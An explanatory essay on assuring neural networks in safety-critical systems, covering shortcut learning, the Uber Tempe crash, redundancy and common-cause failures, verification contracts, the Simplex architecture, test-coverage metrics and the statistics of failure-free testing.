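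The inspection produces a hypothesis about what a feature represents, and the last step can show that the feature affects the output. The network may still use a shortcut even if no feature on the list looks suspicious, because the reconstruction loses some information and a shortcut may be spread over several features. Tracing a whole shortcut from pixels to output is even harder. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), no known earlier work had identified the internal circuit behind a shortcut in a medical vision transformer, although researchers had documented the shortcuts themselves for years.

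### Does a safety case need explanations?

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. They base this definition on the car and aviation industries, where a manufacturer demonstrates before release that a product behaves correctly, and investigators later explain any unexpected behaviour. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explanation a prerequisite for using such networks in hospitals. They argue that testing at new hospitals is not enough, because some shortcuts also work there. Their networks could still recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so even the performance they retained there might not have come from detecting signs of disease.

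Other researchers rely on tests. Zech and colleagues note that their network has almost seven million parameters and that the methods for finding out what drives its predictions are inexact. They recommend testing at many different hospitals in realistic use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* builds its safety case mainly on the generalisation error, with interpretability as one of several other properties. A good argument for this is that the error in operation depends only on how often the output is wrong. For example, relying on crosswalk stripes to detect pedestrians would injure nobody if every pedestrian the car met were on a crosswalk.

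The disagreement is about whether the test images include enough cases in which the shortcut fails. If those cases are rare, failures in them barely change the overall score, as with the pedestrians in rain at night. An engineer who has seen a feature for stripes has a reason to collect 1,000 images of people stepping out between parked cars and count the misses. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking through images that one department's scans were stored with black and white reversed, a cue their network had used to tell departments apart with complete accuracy. A list of test conditions drawn up in advance would probably not have included this reversal.

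Explanations therefore help us decide what to test, but they can't replace the tests. DeGrave and colleagues still needed a behavioural experiment to confirm their maps, in which they exchanged markers and measured the output. Confirming a shortcut can be enough to defeat a safety claim, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim, because each method can miss shortcuts. A model's own written explanation is weaker still, since Asadi and colleagues found that models' reasoning about missing images was indistinguishable from their reasoning about real ones.

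Testing alone is less adequate after a crash. Investigators can rerun the recorded images through the detector and confirm that it missed the child, but the manufacturer also needs to know where else its cars will make the same mistake. If adding stripes under the child in the images makes the detector find her, the engineers know which images to collect and have grounds to restrict the system until they have retrained it.

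## How can components that each work cause harm together?

Even a detector that relies on the right features cannot stop a car by itself. Its detections pass through a tracker and a controller before reaching the brakes, and the engineers who built each component made assumptions about the one before it. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the car can hit someone even though every component meets its own specification.

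### Small errors along the chain

Suppose the tracker starts a path only when the detector has marked something in the same place in five successive images. A detector that marks a pedestrian in 95 per cent of images sounds good enough for this. But if its misses are independent, the chance of five marks in a row is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so in almost a quarter of cases the tracker has to wait longer. For a detection rate p, the average wait for five marks in a row is

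(1 − p⁵) / ((1 − p) × p⁵) images.

At thirty images a second and 50 km/h, this gives:

| Detection rate per image | Chance of five in a row | Average wait | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.19 s | 2.7 m |
| 70% | 17% | 0.55 s | 7.6 m |
| 50% | 3% | 2.07 s | 29 m |

The order of the misses also matters. If the detector marks the dismounted cyclist in exactly every other image, its detection rate is 50 per cent, but the tracker never starts a path. The tracker's designers could accept three marks out of five instead of requiring five in a row, and the tracker would then find the cyclist. But suppose the detector also marks a patch of shadow by mistake in 5 per cent of images, again independently. The chance of five such marks in a row is about 1 in 3.2 million, while the chance of at least three in five is about 1 in 860, so the looser rule would make the car far more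 likely to brake for a shadow.

A short delay can cause a collision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in just under 14 metres. It stops in time if it starts braking 15 metres from a pedestrian, but hits her at about 23 km/h if it starts 0.3 seconds later. Processing time also makes detected positions out of date. If the detector takes 0.1 seconds per image, the car has moved 1.4 metres by the time the controller receives its output, and a controller that treats that output as current overestimates the distance to a standing pedestrian by that much.

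When a score moves back and forth across a threshold, the mark flickers. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a pedestrian scores 0.55, 0.45, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.52 in successive images, so her mark keeps appearing and disappearing. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call this kind of output unstable. One remedy they discuss is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40, the mark appears in the third image and stays. They warn that hysteresis may not always be possible, and that two unstable components in succession may amplify the problem.

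A controller's designers might also mistake a detector's confidence score for a probability, and make the car brake hard only for scores above 0.80. Suppose the manufacturer then installs a new detector that finds more pedestrians but gives lower scores. The woman at the kerb now gets 0.75, so the car no longer brakes hard for her, even though the detector has improved and the controller has not changed.

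Ignoring the components' reported confidence is no safer than relying on it. Suppose a radar measures the distance to an obstacle as 20 metres, plus or minus half a metre, and a camera measures it as 40 metres, plus or minus ten. A plain average ignores these error margins and gives 30 metres. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared error gives 20.05 metres, but only if both components report their errors correctly.

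### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radars and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A human operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The system reported no sensor failure, and it detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away.

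| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
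| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle would travel along its lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever the class changed, it ignored the earlier positions. A single position does not show whether something is moving, so after each change the system could not detect that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Her earlier positions would have shown this whether the system classed her as a bicycle or a vehicle.

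Uber had also not programmed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely saw people cross this way.

The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². In such an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid a collision within its limits after the delay, it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.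 In this case, it sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. At the limit of 5 m/s² per second, reaching the full 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second.

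Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the rest. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. However, Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

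The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there.

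Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version included other changes, such as better classification, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

### When two safeguards fail together

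Engineers often add a second channel, such as a lidar alongside the camera, so that one can find a pedestrian the other misses. If each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million times. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both channels. Suppose this accounts for 5 per cent of each channel's misses. Then

joint miss rate = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

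which is about 1 in 20,000, or fifty times the rate for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. If engineers made each channel ten times as reliable without reducing the 5 per cent, the joint rate would fall to about 1 in 200,000. A calculation that assumed independence would promise 1 in 100 million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programs written from the same specification and ran a million tests on each. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, apparently because some inputs were difficult for all the programmers. Two neural networks trained on the same images are even less likely to fail independently, since any type of pedestrian missing from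 the images is new to both. Using different sensors helps, because lidar works in the dark, but heavy rain can impair a lidar and a camera at the same time.

A second channel can also increase the other hazard, unnecessary braking. If either channel can apply the brakes, and each does so unnecessarily once in 10,000 kilometres, the car will brake unnecessarily about once in 5,000 kilometres. Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of this braking, but the car would then not brake for any pedestrian that either channel fails to detect.

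### People as components

In Tempe, the operator was the second channel, and the reliability of the automated driving system affected her attention. The NTSB cites research on automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should and are worse at noticing its failures when it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also recently reduced the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos of its operators.

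Drivers supervising an automated car can watch the road and still crash when the automation does not respond to a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had participants supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in their path, and the automation did not respond. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed, although they were looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that, besides watching the road, drivers have to understand that they need to act.

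People may feel safer on a test track than on a public road, so 28 per cent is not an estimate of how many would crash in traffic. The experiment is still strong evidence that a camera checking the driver's gaze cannot guarantee that the driver will take over in time. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed such cameras, with a chime that sounded when operators looked away for several seconds, and brought back the second crew member.

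Emergency braking is different because the driver stays in charge and the system is only a backup. Drivers might still pay less attention because they have it. However, the 27 per cent reduction in crashes that IIHS found already includes the effect of any lost attention, which was evidently too small to cancel the benefit.

People can also rely on a system too little. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, a busy controller may ignore even correct ones, which the researchers call disuse. Another controller may accept a recommendation without understanding it, which they call misuse. The same unstable output can cause both reactions, so engineers have to consider them when designing the assistant, not just when training its users.

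### A contract for the network

Testing a network alone will not reveal such problems. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) therefore recommends analysing the whole system as well as the network in detail. Assume-guarantee verification connects the two analyses. Engineers write a contract for the network's outputs, prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the outputs meet it, and check separately whether they do.

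For emergency braking at 50 km/h, the contract might be calculated from the car's braking distance, which is 13.8 metres on a dry road. If the detector, tracker and brakes need 0.6 seconds to respond, the car travels another 8.3 metres before it starts to brake. The detector must therefore start marking a pedestrian in the car's path from at least 22.1 metres away, and often enough for the tracker to follow her. That distance rises to 32.4 metres on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², so the contract depends on an assumption about the road. It also assumes that the pedestrian is visible in time, because no detector can meet it for a child who runs out from behind a van ten metres ahead.

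Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, set out such a proof for a braking system that responds to traffic lights. In simplified form:

- The network labels every red light "red".
- If the label is "red", the rest of the system stops the car within three seconds.
- Therefore the car stops within three seconds whenever the light is red.

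The second line concerns conventional components, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. For the first line, they propose grouping similar training images and proving that the network is robust around the centre of each group. They had tried this on the aircraft collision networks, which have only five inputs, and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong labels. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside these regions, so the system also needs a guard that recognises such inputs and triggers a safe response.

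A contract can allow some incorrect outputs. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) worked out which errors an aircraft could tolerate from TaxiNet, a network that estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line of a taxiway. They removed the network from the model and let the estimates take any value. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of estimates that would keep the aircraft on the taxiway and within 35 degrees of the line.

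In the coarsest model, position and angle have three possible values each, so there are nine possible estimates. If the aircraft is right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable, including two that are wrong, because each makes the controller turn left. The method also worked with 303 possible estimates, which took the program about 82 seconds.

The same rules can serve as a runtime monitor, since they need only the network's estimates. But the monitor does not have the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject any sequence of estimates that might be dangerous, including many that are safe. In a model based on TaxiNet's performance on 11,108 images, the chance that the network breaks the rules at some point approached 1 as the run got longer, even for the more accurate of two versions. The guarantee therefore requires a safe response whenever the monitor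 raises an alarm, and it assumes that the models of the controller and the aircraft are correct. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies a related approach to landing aircraft by camera in its case studies.

### Verifying the closed loop

A contract gives little information about how often the system will fail if the network sometimes breaks it. Closed-loop verification estimates this by following the cycle in which each output changes the system's position, which changes the next input. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, applied it to TaxiNet as follows:

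1. They sorted labelled images by lighting, and counted how often the network gave each estimate for each true position and angle.
2. They turned these counts into probabilities.
3. They combined the probabilities with models of the controller and the aircraft. For each position and angle, this gives the chance of moving to every other position and angle in the next step.
4. They repeated the step 20 times for each lighting condition and calculated the chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line.

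TaxiNet's estimate of the angle was right for 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The table gives the highest probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps, if the aircraft has at least a 90 per cent probability of starting straight on the centre line.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
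| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Random mixture at every step | 30.7% |

In bright light, the network gets the angle wrong in about one in eleven images, but the aircraft fails in at most 3 per cent of 40-step runs because later estimates usually correct the error. In the dark, the errors tend to be in the same direction. When the aircraft was straight on the line, the network gave one wrong angle for 621 dark images and the correct angle for only 499. The random mixture ignores how lighting persists, so its failure estimate is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

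The calculation assumes that the images represent actual use and that each error depends only on the lighting and the aircraft's current position and angle. A long tyre mark that causes the network to err in every image would break the second assumption, as would the pattern on the pedestrian's coat, and the true risk could then be much higher. For a car, the model would also have to include how pedestrians move, including how they might react to the car.

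Engineers also rarely know in advance how conditions will change. Watson and colleagues prove that if each period has a failure probability of at most ε whatever came before it, then k periods in any order have one of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1 per cent, the calculated risk is 9.6 per cent over ten periods and 63 per cent over a hundred. The true risk may be lower, because the rule assumes the worst case in every period.

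### A simpler controller in reserve

Some designs let the network control the system only while a simpler controller could still take over safely. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a monitor checks that the simple controller could still keep the system safe. The monitor switches to the simple controller before that stops being true. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, whatever the complex one does.

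The simple controller in a car might do nothing except brake in a straight line at 4 m/s². If switching takes 0.2 seconds, it needs

13.9 × 0.2 + 13.9² / (2 × 4) ≈ 27 metres

of clear road at 50 km/h, so the monitor has to switch while at least that much is left. Proving this calculation is easy. The difficult part is knowing whether the road is clear. If the monitor gets that information from the detector, a pedestrian whom the detector misses is invisible to the monitor too, and the guarantee fails. A radar can measure distance without a neural network, but it may also report a metal drain cover as an obstacle. A separate sensor therefore makes the shared failure less likely at the price of more false braking.

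The Simplex architecture works best where ordinary sensors can directly measure the dangerous quantity, such as an aircraft's speed or angle. It also relies on the simple controller having a safe action available. Stopping is usually safe on a city street but may not be safe in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing.

Uber's system had a monitor of sorts, which detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its fallback was a person who received an alarm one second later. A design that relies on a human fallback has to allow time for that person to look up, understand the danger and act. False alarms can also undermine this design, because engineers who don't trust an alarm will be tempted to delay the response to it, as with Uber's one-second suppression of braking.

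### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end driving network does the work of a separate detector, tracker and controller, turning sensor data into a path or into steering and throttle. The networks that Mallak and Maalouf tested in 2026 worked this way. Because training adjusts all the layers together, later layers can adapt to the errors of earlier ones. Nobody has to write rules for how many detections start a track or what happens to an object's history when its class changes, so an end-to-end network could not have failed in Tempe because of Uber's rule for discarding an object's past positions.

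A network that outputs only steering and throttle could, however, learn an equivalent fault. It might give too little weight to an object's past positions when the object's appearance is ambiguous, and engineers would have no written rule in which to find the mistake. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because Uber's system recorded a class and a predicted path at each moment, but this kind of network leaves no such record. The interaction risk between components becomes an understanding risk inside the network, and engineers have to investigate it with less certain methods such as attribution maps, edits and probes.

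Some recent systems add outputs that people can read. *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a network that produces written reasoning together with a planned path in 99 milliseconds. Training rewards the network when the reasoning and the path agree, because otherwise they might not. Even if they agree, the text may not describe what caused the network to choose the path. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a compromise in which the components train together, but the system still outputs objects and road features, and a separate layer checks the planned path while the car is driving.

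End-to-end networks rule out only some of the remedies. Engineers cannot write a contract about marked pedestrians if the network does not mark pedestrians. They can still verify the closed loop by measuring how often the network gives each steering command in each situation, although city traffic has far more situations than a taxiway. They can also write a contract for the final path, for example that it never passes within a metre of a person, but checking it requires another component that locates people.

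Nvidia uses such a component in the driving software it announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, and a conventional set of modules runs in parallel as a safeguard. The questions about redundancy apply here too, because the two sets of software may share sensors, and something has to determine which of them controls the car when their outputs conflict.

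## How much testing supports a claim that failures are rare?

A manufacturer has to decide when it has tested its networks and safeguards enough. Software engineers usually check whether their tests have run every part of the program. Statisticians count how often the system has worked without a failure, then calculate how high the failure rate could still be. Researchers have tried to apply both approaches to neural networks.

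### Covering the nodes

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's nodes that are active for at least one test image. A node usually counts as active if its sum is above zero, though testers can set a higher threshold. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, needed only two images to activate every node of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits. They then found many more images for which LeNet-1 gave different answers from similar networks.

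Sun and colleagues adapted a stricter measure from avionics, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision on its own. In their version, a node in one layer is the condition and a node in the next layer is the decision. Under their sign-sign criterion, two inputs cover this pair of nodes if:

- the condition node switches between active and inactive,
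- no other node in its layer switches, and
- the decision node also switches.

Coverage is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value.

Their example is a toy network with two inputs and three nodes in each inner layer. The table shows each node's sum for two inputs.

| Node | Sum for (0.1, 0) | Sum for (0, −1) | Switches |
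|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, node 1 (condition) | 0.4 | −1 | yes |
| First layer, node 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| First layer, node 3 | −0.1 | −1 | no |
| Second layer, node 1 (decision) | 0.8 | −14 | yes |

A sum of exactly zero counts as active here, so node 2 does not switch, and the two inputs cover the pair. But the decision node gives the condition node a weight of only 2, so the condition node's switch lowers the decision node's sum by just 0.8. Node 2 has a weight of −7 and rises from 0 to 2, which lowers the sum by another 14. If only the condition node had changed, the sum would have been exactly zero and the decision node would have stayed active.

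A condition in an ordinary program is either true or false, so testers can isolate its effect by keeping the other conditions the same. The sign-sign criterion applies this idea to nodes, but it doesn't establish that one node affects another independently, because the other nodes' values can change a great deal while their signs stay the same.

Sun and colleagues also used the criterion to generate tests. As long as the same nodes stay active, a network is a weighted sum, so a standard solver can find the closest second image that meets the criterion. They tried this on ten networks that classify handwritten digits, each at least 97 per cent accurate. Sign-sign coverage was 86.7 to 100 per cent, and 5.8 to 18.9 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial examples. For VGG-16, the large photograph network, they used a faster search and groups of nodes instead of single ones. There, 10.5 to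 14.6 per cent of the tests were adversarial.

The method finds failures, but a search for the smallest change that switches a node is likely to find adversarial examples whether or not coverage is a good measure. To justify using coverage to decide when to stop testing, researchers would have to show that test sets with higher coverage reveal more failures than equally large sets with lower coverage.

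### Does higher coverage reveal more failures?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, examined this with 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which predict steering angles. They modified standard attacks to activate a wider variety of nodes, then compared neuron coverage with the attacks' success. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. The method may partly explain these results, because an attack that also has to activate idle nodes has less freedom to change the label. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they do not call it useless.

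The sign-sign criterion is harder to satisfy, but that does not make it more informative. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on five networks. Neuron coverage was between 67.65 and 100 per cent, and sign-sign coverage between 5.77 and 44.17 per cent. They then checked whether 14 versions of the coverage measures respond to changes that should matter:

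- When they replaced some ordinary digits with adversarial ones, sign-sign coverage rose, but neuron coverage with a threshold of zero did not.
- They trained a network to read any digit with a white square in the corner as a 7. Sign-sign coverage stayed at 0 per cent whether or not the test set contained such images.
- It also stayed at 0 per cent for sets of 800 images, whether they contained one digit or all ten.

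A measure that fails to detect nine missing digits would be little help in checking whether a set of street images leaves out some kind of pedestrian.

Measures that compare test images with the training data seem to do better. In the experiments by Usman and colleagues, measures that count node values outside the training range rose with both the adversarial images and the white squares. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that error detection correlates positively with surprise coverage, but not with measures based on node outputs alone. Surprise coverage uses the distance between the node values for a test image and those for training images, as some monitors for unfamiliar inputs do. The correlation is plausible because networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. It is a good reason to include such images in a test, but it does not show how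 often a car will encounter them.

More refined measures of coverage can also lose the properties that help testers decide when to stop. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise a 2023 measure called NLC, which is based on how widely node values vary. Suppose two tests give a node the values 10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with values of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers have no value at which to stop.

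Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, explain why measuring test coverage does not work for neural networks as it does for ordinary software. In safety-related software, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If every test passes but some code has not run, a requirement is missing, the program does something unnecessary, or the engineers need more tests. This check depends on four conditions: complete requirements, requirements that engineers can break down to the level of the code, a close link between code and behaviour, and an efficient way to measure coverage. Ashmore and Banks conclude that none of these holds for neural networks.

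They still see other uses for the measures, such as comparing training and test data or choosing between two networks that perform equally well. But no known formula converts a coverage score into a failure rate, so a detector could pass a test set with full coverage and still miss one pedestrian in a hundred.

### Counting demands without a failure

The statistical approach starts with a target failure rate. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the limits for the four safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function has to be. A function that acts only when needed may fail at most once in 10 demands at level 1 and once in 10,000 at level 4. For emergency braking, a demand would be one occasion when the car has to brake for a pedestrian. Unnecessary braking happens when there is no demand, so engineers have to measure that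 hazard separately, for instance per hour of driving.

Suppose the true probability of failure on demand is p and the demands are independent. The chance of n demands in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, testers need enough demands that a system with exactly that failure probability would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

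0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 = 29,955.8

They therefore need 29,956 demands without a single failure. The same calculation for the other limits gives:

| Highest acceptable failure probability | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below a small value p, testers need about 3/p demands without a failure. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 demands. If one failure occurs, they need about 47,400 demands in total to make the same claim.

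A system has to be considerably better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 would fail the test 95 per cent of the time. One with a probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, would still fail about a quarter of the time, and the manufacturer would have to continue testing.

Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a target for road vehicles of no more than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. Showing that a vehicle meets this target would require about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars driving day and night about 34 years. Road testing before release can therefore support a modest claim, but it cannot by itself support one this strong.

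### Seventeen minutes of video

A camera that takes thirty images a second produces 29,956 images in less than 17 minutes. If each image counted as an independent demand, a 17-minute drive without a missed detection would support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The images are not independent because successive images show the same people in the same clothes and light. If each pedestrian is in view for ten seconds, the 17 minutes contain about 100 people, with 300 images of each. A detector that finds a woman in one image will probably find her in the next, so the other 299 images of her add little information. With 100 independent demands and no failures, testers can claim only that the failure probability is at most about 3 per cent, which is 300 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

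Even a weak connection between images matters. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent observations would give an average of the same precision:

total images / (1 + (images per person − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between results for the same person is only 0.1, the 29,956 images provide about as much evidence as 970 independent ones (29,956 / 30.9). Counting people instead of images reduces this problem, but people who cross the same street on the same evening share the weather and lighting, so their results may also be correlated.

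*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* treats dependence between successive demands as less of a problem. It cites a belief among researchers that the effect is negligible when failures are rare or absent, but says this needs further study. The belief may be reasonable for separate encounters with pedestrians, but it is hard to accept for 300 images of one person.

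The demands must also be a random sample of actual use, and most collections of test images are not. Goldman and Tsotsos compare them to quota samples in opinion polls, where interviewers fill a fixed number of places in each group with whoever is easiest to reach. If a manufacturer collected 1,000 images of pedestrians in rain at night, but took them all on three convenient streets, the usual error margins would not apply to other streets, and collecting more images on the same three would not fix this.

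They conclude that evaluating models on such test sets has little statistical foundation, and recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions. This goes too far as an argument against statistics in general, because they accept that every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year can be a random sample for that hospital if the images change little from year to year. Recordings of every pedestrian encounter in a fleet of cars would be a similar sample of that fleet's driving.

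### When the network or the traffic changes

The formula also assumes that p stays the same from the first demand to the last. Retraining a detector changes its weights, so the earlier results describe the old network and, strictly, the count of demands starts again from zero. Engineers can run the new network on the old recordings, but a good result is weaker evidence if they used those recordings to design or choose the update. Recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the new detector had made the car brake earlier.

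A change in the operational profile can weaken the evidence just as much, even if the network stays the same. Suppose the 29,956 demands come from a city where 1 per cent occur in rain. That gives only about 300 rainy demands, so the failure probability in rain could still be as high as 1 per cent. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a city where 20 per cent of demands occur in rain, the overall failure probability could be 0.2 × 1 per cent, or 1 in 500, which is twenty times the original limit.

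### Starting from the worst prior

The 95 per cent in these calculations means that a detector with a failure rate at or above the limit would have passed the test no more than 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the detector meets the target. To calculate that, an assessor also needs a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. Bayesian inference multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

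Nobody has a good basis for a complete prior on a new detector's failure rate. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the *Safety Framework* in 2020, warn that standard choices, such as treating all rates as equally likely, add unjustified assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic. They use conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and of all the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

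For example, suppose that before road testing an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and has no opinion about how the remaining 20 per cent is distributed. The manufacturer wants to claim that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The car then completes 29,956 demands without a failure. The worst prior consists of two parts:

1. It places the 80 per cent at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest rate allowed for this part. A detector with that rate would pass the test with a probability of 0.741.
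2. It places the 20 per cent just above 1 in 10,000. Such a detector breaks the claim but has the best possible chance of passing anyway, which is 0.050.

The confidence in the claim after the test is therefore at least

(0.8 × 0.741) / (0.8 × 0.741 + 0.2 × 0.050) = 0.983

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 29,956 demands | Demands needed for 95% |
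|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | 94% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | 98% | about 17,300 |

Good evidence from development can therefore reduce road testing considerably, but only if it supports a stricter figure than the final claim. If the assessor's 80 per cent confidence applied to 1 in 10,000 itself, the worst prior would place 80 per cent of the probability exactly at that rate and the rest just above it. Both rates would give practically the same chance of passing any test, so the confidence would stay at 80 per cent however far the cars drove.

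In this example, a single failure would reduce the confidence to zero, because the worst prior would then place the 80 per cent at a failure probability of zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, the assessor would have to add further knowledge, such as a lowest plausible failure rate.

The method is conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor has not stated. If the 80 per cent is too optimistic, or the demands are not independent, the result can also be too optimistic.

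### Where could the initial confidence come from?

Zhao and colleagues want to derive it from the work done during development. To connect each stage with the failure rate, they split the network's error in operation into three parts:

- The *estimation error* is the difference between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture. Better training reduces it.
- The *approximation error* is the difference between that best network and the best possible classifier of any kind. A better choice of architecture reduces it.
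- The *Bayes error* is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong.

If a detector's error is 1.35 per cent, the best network with its architecture would reach 0.6 per cent, and no classifier could do better than 0.2 per cent, then the three parts of the error are 0.75, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. In practice, nobody knows the lowest error rate that a pedestrian detector's architecture, or any classifier, could reach. The split helps engineers see what each stage of development is for, but does not give them a number for the prior.

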